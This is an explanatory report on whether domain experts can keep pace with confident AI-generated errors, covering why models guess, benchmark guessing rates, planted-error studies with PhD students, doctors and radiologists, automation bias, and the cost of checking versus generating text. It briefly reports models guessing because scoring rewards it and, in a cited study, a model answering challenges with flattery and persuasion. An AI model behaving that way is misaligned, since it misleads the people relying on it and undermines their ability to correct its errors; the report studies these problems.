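# Can domain experts keep pace with confident AI-generated errors in their fields?

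## What would it mean for experts to keep pace with AI errors?

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write new text on request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They write good prose quickly and cheaply about almost anything, but some of what they write is false. The false parts tend to have the same even, well-informed tone as the true ones, so a reader who does not know the subject can't easily tell them apart.

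Domain experts are the obvious people to tell an AI's errors from its correct statements. They include doctors, lawyers, programmers, historians and anyone else who knows a field well enough to judge claims about it. There are only so many of them, and most have other work to do. Whether they can keep pace depends partly on whether they can tell that a statement is wrong, and partly on whether they can deal with wrong statements as quickly as new ones arrive. Even a specialist who recognises every error on sight will fall behind if too many arrive.

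### Confident errors

A confident error is a false statement presented with no sign of doubt and in the style of a competent source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of first author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", finished in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. The university was right and the subject was roughly right, but the real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", and the year was 2001. The other two chatbots gave the wrong university, one naming Harvard and the other MIT.

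A hallucination is content that a language model makes up and presents as fact. One common form is the invented reference, a citation to a paper, book or court case that does not exist. "Confident error" is a broader term that also covers popular misconceptions, which a model can repeat from its training text. People make confident errors too. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in a written exam, and point out that bluffs are often very specific, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". Readers take precision as a sign of knowledge, so the wrong detail makes the bluff more believable.

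A liar believes a statement is false and wants somebody to accept it anyway. A confident error needs no such intention, and Kalai and colleagues explain such errors without one. This matters in practice because historians and cross-examining lawyers often find falsehoods by asking who gains from them, and nobody gains from a made-up dissertation title.

Typing mistakes differ from confident AI errors because a misspelled word is visible on the page and usually leaves the meaning intact. Language models avoid most spelling mistakes, as Kalai and colleagues note, so editors and examiners lose a cue they have long used to spot careless work.

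Recognizing that AI wrote a paragraph is also different from knowing whether the paragraph is right. Much AI-written text is true, and people wrote plenty of nonsense before there were language models.

### Why models guess

Developers train a language model in two broad stages, and Kalai and colleagues find a source of error in each.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. One might expect a model that had read only true sentences to write only true sentences. Kalai and colleagues prove otherwise, by way of an imaginary test. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them plausible falsehoods picked at random, and sort them using the model: any statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability counts as valid. Every falsehood that slips through is a sentence to which the model gives real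 probability, so it will sometimes write that sentence. The result is a lower bound:

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the sorting test) − two correction terms

The first correction is small when plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths. The second is small when the model is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration.

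Birthdays illustrate the bound. No pattern predicts them, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, then a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It should get Einstein's right, because so many documents repeat it. This is a problem for experts because errors of this type should cluster in obscure facts, where the fewest people can notice them.

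The second stage, post-training, should correct this by teaching the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this training. Most benchmarks (the standard tests developers use to compare models) give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know".

Suppose a model is 20% sure of its best answer, and answers it gives at that confidence are right one time in five. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess earns on average 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points, and "I don't know" earns 0. Over a hundred such questions, guessing gains 20 points and produces 80 confident errors, none of which is penalized. If each wrong answer instead loses one point, a guess averages 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 points. A hundred guesses then lose 60 points, so saying "I don't know" is the better policy. For this model, the two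 policies score equally when the penalty is a quarter of a point.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state in each question that the model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Even with web search, right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing when the search finds no answer.

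The arithmetic is sound, but it is harder to say how much of the guessing in real products comes from benchmark scoring, because the 2025 paper bases its argument on incentives and does not train the same model under two scoring rules to compare them. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models independently of their makers, agrees that penalty-free grading pushes developers towards models that attempt every question, but adds that an attempt that might fail can be welcome in other work, such as writing new software features. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the paper, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The leading models differ enormously in how often they abstain, as we would expect if that is right.

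### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test that Artificial Analysis uses. The original version had 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, each meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. The model can't search the web. It is told that it should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades the answers. For a question on the heating value of coal coke, for instance, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a statement of uncertainty counts as not attempted.

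From these grades Jackson and colleagues compute what they call the hallucination rate:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The formula excludes correct answers. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right, so "guessing rate" is perhaps the clearer name.

Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the question set in October 2026, dropping questions that had become too easy and fixing ambiguous ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a guessing rate of 59% on the new set, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). About three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%.

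The first of these figures, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, so it does not mean that 59% of what the model says is wrong. A model that answered 99 questions out of 100 correctly and the last one wrongly would have a guessing rate of 100%. Multiplying the guessing rate by the share of questions a model did not get right gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly. For Claude Opus 5.5, both shares can be calculated from the guessing rate and the net score of 48 (right answers minus wrong ones, per hundred questions) in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

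| Model | Answered correctly | Guessing rate | Answered wrongly, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Even the last column does not describe everyday use, because the questions are difficult by design and many people use chatbots that can search the web.

Comparisons over time need similar care. Argon's guessing rate was 15% on the older question set, so its drop to 4% reflects a change of questions. The phrase "hallucination rate" also covers more than one measure. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, within three hours, 2%. Artificial Analysis, evidently counting something different, puts the same model's rate at 50%.

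The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports a guessing rate of 50% for Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the older question set. That model got 55% of the questions right, so it got about 22% wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon got 50% right with a guessing rate of 15%, so it got only about 8% wrong. Per hundred questions, Argon gave five fewer right answers and some fifteen fewer wrong ones. A benchmark that counts only right answers ranks Argon below its predecessor, while one that takes off a point per mistake ranks it well above. The two models surely differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring would predict this pattern.

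The rate also doesn't fall with every new release. GPT-6 Astra's rate on the new questions was 50%, and its successor's was 59%. Artificial Analysis now gives 5% of the weight in its overall ranking to not hallucinating and 10% to accuracy on the same test, so developers who care about the ranking have a fairly small incentive to train models to abstain.

### The four steps

An error that reaches the public does not go away when one expert spots it. Someone also has to show that it is wrong, correct the record and change what people believe, as would have been necessary if the false dissertation title had reached an online encyclopedia.

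An expert first has to notice the error. The title is a hard case because boosting and online algorithms are both real topics in machine learning, so a specialist could easily miss the problem. Researchers measure this step with two numbers. The catch rate is the share of wrong items that a checker marks as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items marked as wrong. Both are needed because a checker who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate but be useless.

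AI errors may become harder to notice as models improve. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* observes that obvious hallucinations are easy to catch, and that people may stop checking altogether once AI is right often enough. Psychologists call the underlying habit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite knowing better. People who know about the problem can still fall for it. Axios mentions a book on how AI reshapes reality, in which the *New York Times* found several made-up or misattributed quotes, and a reporter who covered AI and lost a job over AI-invented quotes in a news story.

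Next, somebody has to establish that the statement is wrong, since suspicion alone does not justify changing an encyclopedia. The time or money this takes is the checking cost. Someone could check the dissertation title in a university library catalogue in minutes, whereas a doubtful step in a mathematical proof might take a specialist days. Asking the model again is a poor shortcut. Axios describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group staff challenged answers they believed were wrong, and the model responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques. When claims arrive faster than people can check them, a backlog of unchecked claims builds up, and checkers turn to triage, deciding quickly which claims deserve a full check.

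The person who finds a mistake often depends on someone else to correct the record. Anyone may be able to edit an online encyclopedia, but only a publisher can retract a paper (formally withdraw it from the scientific record), and only a court can amend its own ruling. Correcting the original also leaves copies elsewhere unchanged.

Many people who read the false title last week will never see the correction. Some who do will keep using the false information in later reasoning, even though they know it was corrected. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

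Experts keep pace only if each of these steps can handle errors as fast as they arrive. If each step dealt successfully with 80% of the errors that reached it, only about 41% of errors would be dealt with successfully at all four. Speed at one step doesn't make up for slowness at another, so a tool that doubles the number of errors noticed just lengthens the queue for whoever has to verify them. Errors that a reviewer or editor stops before publication take the least work, because the last two steps are then unnecessary.

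### Three kinds of load

Not everything that takes up an expert's time is false. For example, volunteers who maintain free software receive reports of security flaws from strangers, and many of these reports are now written with AI.

Some reports describe a flaw that does not exist, and a low guessing rate in the underlying models would reduce their number. Other reports are true but too numerous for the volunteers to handle, as the maintainers of the data-transfer program curl have experienced. These contain no false belief to correct, but they take just as long to read and test, and more accurate models could well increase the workload. Still others are duplicates, sent in by several people using similar tools. A duplicate is quick to dismiss once recognised, but recognising it requires knowing what has already been reported, and two reports of the same flaw may look quite different.

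People often use "AI slop" to mean any AI-generated error. The term properly means low-quality AI-generated material that someone submitted or published without checking, and such material isn't necessarily false. A software maintainer, for example, usually has to open a bug report to find out whether its claims are true.

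## How often do experts catch a wrong AI statement in their own field?

In experiments, people with relevant training have missed somewhere between a quarter and a little over half of the errors in text or advice from AI systems. Researchers often measure this with planted errors, known mistakes that they insert to count how many the checkers find. The experiments differ in how well the checkers knew the subject, how long they had and whether they could look things up, so no single figure should carry much weight.

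### Specialists checking AI research reports

In the experiment that comes closest to answering this question, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (*DeepFact*, 2026) asked PhD students to check deep research reports, which are long documents that an AI system writes after searching the web and combining what it finds. The students worked in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, and each had published at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the area they checked.

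Each student wrote six research questions about that area. Three AI systems, one from OpenAI, one from Google and one open-source, each wrote two reports in reply. The student then kept the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. Huang and colleagues told the students that the work contained hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them. Few people who read AI text in ordinary life know the subject this well or have this much reason to be careful.

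A deep research report can contain hundreds of claims, so the students checked a sample of about 40 from each. The sample favoured claims that mattered to the report's argument and claims that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. About a quarter of the items were hidden test claims with known answers. Huang and colleagues made the false ones by altering real sentences from the reports. In a passage on antibiotic resistance, they credited two papers with each other's findings. In another, they changed the share of bacterial cells carrying a resistance gene from "one in 1,000" to one in 300. In a third, they changed persistence from one of several factors linked to language learners' listening scores to the main factor.

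AI systems make similar errors unprompted. One report in the study cited a 2024 trial, PILLAR, for the finding that 75% of US participants preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to a daily pill. The trial was still running, and the press release listed as the source did not mention the trial.

Working without an AI checker, the students judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they reported high confidence. The 50% expected from a coin toss is the wrong baseline for that score because 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false. Someone who marked every claim as unsupported, without reading any, would have scored 84%. (This counts "contradicted" and "inconclusive" as the same answer, as Huang and colleagues do when they score automated checkers.) But that person would also have rejected all 23 true claims, a false-alarm rate of 100%. Accuracy is a poor measure when so many of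 the claims are false, so the students' lower score doesn't show that their judgments were less useful.

The share of false claims the students caught is more informative than their overall score, and it must be between 53% and 73%. A score of 60.8% means 87 right answers out of 143. If the students got all 23 true claims right, they caught 64 of the 120 false ones, or 53%. If they got every true claim wrong, they caught 87, or 73%. The real figure is probably nearer 53%, because the true claims were narrow and came with a supporting citation, so they were fairly easy to confirm.

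Few of the missed errors were matters of opinion. When Huang and colleagues later revealed the hidden claims and explained how they had made them, the students agreed with 99.3% of the official verdicts. A bigger weakness is that fifteen reports at three per student come to only five students, so one careless person could shift the result. Whether PhD students count as experts is also debatable. Huang and colleagues chose them because more senior researchers often seemed to pay less attention to fine detail in early trials, but they did not measure this difference.

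Those early trials also suggest that expertise is narrower than job titles imply. A specialist in training language models by trial and error was slower and less reliable when checking a report on models that look up documents before they answer, although both are topics in language-model research. Checkers stayed focused for the first several claims, then got worse as a session went on.

### Judging an AI checker's evidence

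Huang and colleagues next gave the students an AI agent's verdict on each claim and its reasons. When the agent and the student disagreed, the student decided whose evidence was better. The students knew that both they and the agent could be wrong, but not how good the agent was. Two more rounds followed, each with a stronger agent.

| Round | What the students did | Hidden claims judged correctly | Claims that needed work | Share of expert time |
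|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Checked alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | Judged disputes with a basic agent running on GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | Judged disputes with a purpose-built agent running on GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | Judged disputes with the purpose-built agent running on GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

Some of the improvement may have come from rereading, since the students saw the same claims up to four times and no comparison group reread them without an agent. But Huang and colleagues also counted who corrected whom on the hidden claims, and their percentages match the first round of judging.

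| Student alone | Agent | Student after seeing the agent's evidence | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right (learned from the agent) | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right (resisted the agent) | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (stayed wrong) | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (misled by the agent) | 2.8% |

Adding up the rows where the agent was right gives it a score of about 73%. The students scored 61% alone and 80% with the agent, so they were not merely copying it. In 40 cases the agent was right and the student was wrong, and the student switched in 32 of them. In 23 cases the student was right and the agent was wrong, and the student switched in only four. These students were much better at choosing between two arguments than at finding an error unprompted.

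However, the procedure did not improve any of the 16 claims, out of 143, that the student and the agent both got wrong. A student who agrees with the agent has no dispute to judge, so only a better agent can reveal an error they share.

Checking 944 claims, including 323 about computer science that in-house annotators handled, took more than 400 hours of expert time. That is about 25 minutes per claim, or $13 at the students' average pay of roughly $30 an hour. If that average holds for the claims the students checked, their first unaided pass took about 17 minutes per claim. Some hard claims took hours. Later rounds took less time because there were fewer disputes and the students already knew the material.

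Experts with less time could also skip some disputes. Huang and colleagues recalculated the results as if the students had judged only a random share of them in each round. Final accuracy was 89.5% with three-quarters of the disputes judged, 85.3% with half, and 76.2% with a quarter. This is fairly good news for a field with a backlog, because judging half the disputes brought more than four-fifths of the improvement.

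### Programmers checking ChatGPT's answers

An older experiment, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), found a similar catch rate for a different type of claim. It compared ChatGPT's answers with those on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The researchers examined 517 ChatGPT answers by hand and found that 52% contained something incorrect.

Twelve participants then rated pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person, without being told which was which. They could search the web and run the code, but could not open Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They recognised the incorrect answers as incorrect 61% of the time. Each person had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, or around two minutes per answer.

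The same participants picked out the ChatGPT answer 81% of the time, mostly from its formal language, tidy layout and length. They were better at recognizing that ChatGPT had written an answer than at spotting its errors. On average they rated the human answers as more correct, at 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2 for ChatGPT's, so they had some sense of the difference in quality even though they missed many individual errors.

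Only 2% of ChatGPT's code errors were in syntax, the spelling and grammar of code, where a mistake can stop the code from running at all. Nearly half were in the logic, and many others involved functions that don't exist or don't do what the answer claims.

Six of the twelve participants blamed their own lack of expertise for the errors they missed. A statistical test found no significant link between missing an error and knowing the topic, but twelve people and 56 pairs of answers are too few to establish that expertise doesn't help. The ChatGPT of 2023 was far weaker than current models, so the 52% is out of date. The 39% depends partly on how people read and may have changed less, but the errors that remain in newer models could well be harder to spot.

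### Journal reviewers before chatbots

Long before AI-generated errors were a concern, experts missed most planted errors in a study of peer review. Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to several hundred reviewers for a medical journal. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed this average.

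Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on the failings of peer review, each of the trial's three papers contained nine major planted errors and five minor ones. On average, reviewers found between 2.6 and about 3 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%. Results varied widely between reviewers, so some must have found almost none.

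Schroter and colleagues also tested whether training helps. Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and found that it may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors.

These figures probably understate how many errors reviewers can spot. A reviewer who finds two fatal flaws may recommend rejection and stop there, since the editor needs a decision, not a complete list. The students in Huang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had to judge every claim. A catch rate near 30% is still low for reviewers, whose job is to find faults, and reviewers at AI conferences have more recently missed invented references too. Peer review could survive a low catch rate partly because a plausible but wrong paper used to take months to write.

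### Experts who receive wrong advice

Experts also encounter AI errors in advice on questions they are already trying to answer. An expert who notices such an error still has to decide what to do about it.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested 12 people with university degrees and teaching experience. The participants watched 12 teaching videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and explanations for the same videos, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. In the instructions, they warned participants that the AI could be wrong but did not mention deliberate errors.

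The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and with 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 51% of the undeserved praise and 40% of the undeserved criticism. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% when the planted score was two points off to 41% at three points and 55% at four. Even when the AI gave the top score to something that deserved the bottom one, or the reverse, raters missed the error in nearly half of their judgments.

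Even a false-alarm rate of 10% matters a lot when errors are rare. Suppose an AI judge gives 100 scores, five of them wrong, and the raters perform as they did here. They would flag about two of the wrong scores and nine or ten of the right ones. Fewer than one flag in five would point to a real error, and someone would have to spend time working out which.

The raters seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognise a bad AI score without acting on it. But a rater who has already given the right score should keep it when the AI is wrong, and only about 11 of the 312 judgments on planted errors moved towards the false score. The raters' reluctance to revise therefore mostly protected them from the planted errors, though it was less helpful when the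 AI was right.

The 44% calls for caution because the planted errors were wrong scores, not false facts, and a score such as "this video deserves a 2 for pacing" is partly a matter of taste. Before the raters saw the AI's output, their own scores agreed only moderately. Their fields also did not match every video. One biology video wrongly placed DNA copying in the first stage of cell division, when it happens before division begins. The AI judge detected the error, but all twelve raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. They were not necessarily experts in biology, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge.

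Doctors are a clearer case of experts with the right training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

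Three assessors, who did not know which doctors had received flawed advice, graded the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

Those averages cover all six cases, including three on which both groups received good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the overall gap of about 14 points would be about 29 points on the three with wrong advice, and the doctors would have named the right diagnosis in roughly 60% of the cases with wrong advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice may be larger still.

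In the trial, doctors with flawed AI advice did worse than doctors with good advice. Because no group worked without AI, some of that gap may come from the loss of useful help rather than harm from the errors. Other research suggests that the errors also do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly from its starting level.

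Radiologists showed a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms (breast X-rays), each with a suggested category for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

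| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at three levels of experience read mammograms about equally well when the AI suggestion they saw was right. Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of those mammograms right. Results may differ with real AI products, because the researchers made up the suggestions and deliberately made nearly a third of the later ones wrong.

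### Why knowledge protects only partly

Automation bias is the explanation for missed errors that has the most evidence from experts themselves. The radiologists and the 223 health professionals both show it, and the trial in Pakistan is at least consistent with it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when a claim is harder to check. Deferring on such claims is a problem because they are where an expert's independent judgment would be most useful.

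Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics reports in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of its research, that clinicians resisted wrong AI explanations better than lay people did. But clinicians became noticeably more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

The experiments on advice may have come out so differently partly because of when participants saw the AI's answer. Dong and colleagues' raters and Huang and colleagues' students all recorded their own answers first, and they seldom abandoned a right answer after seeing wrong AI output. The radiologists had a suggestion with each image and followed it far more often. This is only a plausible reading, because the tasks differ in many other ways, but experts could easily act on it by writing down a judgment before asking the AI.

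People are also poor at noticing when advice has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a study of 185 medical students, of whom 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy had not changed did. They could apparently tell that the AI had influenced them, but not whether it had made them more accurate or less. The students had not yet started clinical training, so the result may not apply to experienced doctors.

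Experts can also reject AI advice that is correct. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, people override algorithmic advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate than they are. This effect appears in roughly 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts, according to the magazine. Telling doctors to be more suspicious of AI could therefore lead them to catch more errors but also to reject more correct advice.

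People pay less attention when errors are rare. Stein argues in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, much as Axios does, that people stop checking a reliable system, but the essay, which lists three AI tools as co-authors, offers no new data. The best evidence on experts comes from cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known cancers into a screening service's ordinary work, where very few patients have cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a test where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

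The mammogram study involved no AI, but its finding may matter for the experiments that did, because errors were common in them. Half of the doctors in Pakistan got bad advice on three cases out of six. About 30% of the later suggestions given to the radiologists were wrong, and about 40% of the claims that Huang and colleagues' students checked were unsupported, counting both planted and natural errors. Current models can be wrong far less often. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 2% on Artificial Analysis' test. If people checking AI text also miss more errors when errors are rare, these experiments overstate how many they would catch in everyday use.

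The evidence that fluent wording makes experts miss AI errors is thin, although it is usually the first explanation people give. Seven of the twelve participants in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* said that ChatGPT's logical, easy-to-read explanations had made them believe wrong answers, but these were self-reports, and the study did not vary the wording to test its effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. Fluency also can't be the only cause, because the radiologists deferred to a suggested category, not a well-written paragraph.

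Researchers have properly tested the effect of explanation length in experiments, but only on lay people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely it was that a language model's answers to questions on academic subjects and trivia were right. In one set of experiments, the answers came with a long explanation, a short one or none.

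Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is not a meaningful difference. The models' own internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from the models' ordinary explanations.

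The participants rated answers that began "I am not sure" much lower than answers that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A confident error is harmful partly because its wording gives readers no sign of doubt.

Experts should depend on such cues less than the participants did, since most participants could not have answered the academic questions themselves. When participants overruled the model, their answers were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. It is still unclear whether long explanations also sway experts. They might, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations of an AI's decision do not reliably reduce automation bias among clinicians and sometimes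 increase trust in wrong recommendations.

People may have the right knowledge and not use it. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, studied the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable after meeting it before. For example, reading that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots made people more likely to rate that statement as true later, even if they could correctly name the skirt as a kilt when asked. A repeated sentence is easier to process, and the participants seem to have relied on that ease without consulting what they knew. They were university students judging general knowledge, so it is uncertain how far the effect extends to specialists judging their own subject.

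The students in Huang and colleagues' study may have done something similar when they missed at least a quarter of the false claims and later accepted almost every correction. But agreeing with a correction is easier than finding the error, so some students may not have known the right answer until they were given it. For example, a specialist could know both of the antibiotic resistance findings whose citations were swapped and still not remember which paper reported which.

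## How much more does checking cost than generating?

In January 2013, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini remarked that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. According to *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a blog post about the saying, he had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* just before watching a journalist and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attack each other on television. Brandolini was talking about arguments between people, and by "an order of magnitude" he presumably meant "a lot".

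Researchers have since put figures on the money and hours that generating and checking take. The ratio of checking to generating ranges from well under one to more than a hundred, depending on the kind of text, who wrote it and who checks it.

### A machine checking machines

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind DeepFact, priced both writing and checking AI-generated text in *VEX-Bench*. Seven language models wrote 5,880 misleading news-style articles on 60 topics in areas such as health, politics and finance. An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, then checked the articles' claims. The averages exclude refusals and unusable outputs.

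| Model that wrote the article | Writing, US cents | Checking, US cents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Average, all seven models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The average is surprisingly close to Brandolini's guess, but the range matters more. Checking an article cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote it, while the cost of writing one varied more than thirtyfold. So the ratio of 169 mostly reflects how cheap Grok-4.1-Fast is, since its articles cost only about 40% more to check than Gemini's.

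Web search made up about two-thirds of the checking cost. Huang, Wu and colleagues priced each search at 2.5 cents, one commercial service's rate, which implies between four and five searches per article. If searches were free, the average ratio would drop from about 12 to about 4. The remaining third, the cost of running the model, is an estimate based on the length of the agent's transcripts.

The ratio includes no human time, because the checker was an AI agent. The agent could search the public web, but it couldn't phone a specialist or get unpublished data, so for some claims the 18-cent check found only that the evidence was insufficient. Human checking costs far more. DeepFact's students cost roughly $13 per claim, which would pay for automated checks of about 70 whole articles.

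### How much time experts spend

The largest body of figures on expert checking comes from peer review. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated how long reviewers for academic journals worked in 2020. They started from the 4.70 million articles published that year and assumed that journals accept 55% of the papers they send to reviewers, which implies another 3.85 million reviewed and rejected. They then allowed three reviews for each accepted paper, two for each rejected one and six hours per review:

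4.70 million × 3 + 3.85 million × 2 = 21.8 million reviews

21.8 million × 6 hours = 131 million hours

Reviewing takes about 130 million hours a year, equivalent to 65,000 people reviewing full time at 2,000 hours each. Aczel and colleagues value US reviewers' time at $69.25 an hour, or about $415 a review.

Only the number of articles was counted; the other inputs are estimates. The number of reviews per paper comes from the general industry knowledge of Publons, a company that kept records of reviewing. The six hours per review comes from surveys in which reviewers gave averages of between 5 and 8.5 hours. *Scientific sinkhole*, a later survey, found a median of four hours for a first review and two for reviewing a revision. With those figures, the same calculation gives about 78 million hours. That may be too low, since medians barely reflect the few reviews that take days, but it suggests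 how much the total depends on the uncertain time per review. *Peer Review at Capacity* (Moreno, 2026), an essay by a journal editor, still relies on the 2020 estimate.

Newer figures come from the big machine-learning conferences, which choose papers by peer review much as journals do. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates that reviewing the 2026 batch took 184,000 hours. ICLR had 40,458 papers under review for its 2027 meeting, and *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates the first round of reviews at 375,000 hours, or 188 working years.

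The two estimates aren't comparable, because the same three researchers assumed two hours per review for NeurIPS and three for ICLR. At Aczel and colleagues' figure of six hours per review, ICLR's first round would have taken 750,000 hours. The counts of papers and reviews are much more reliable than the estimates of hours.

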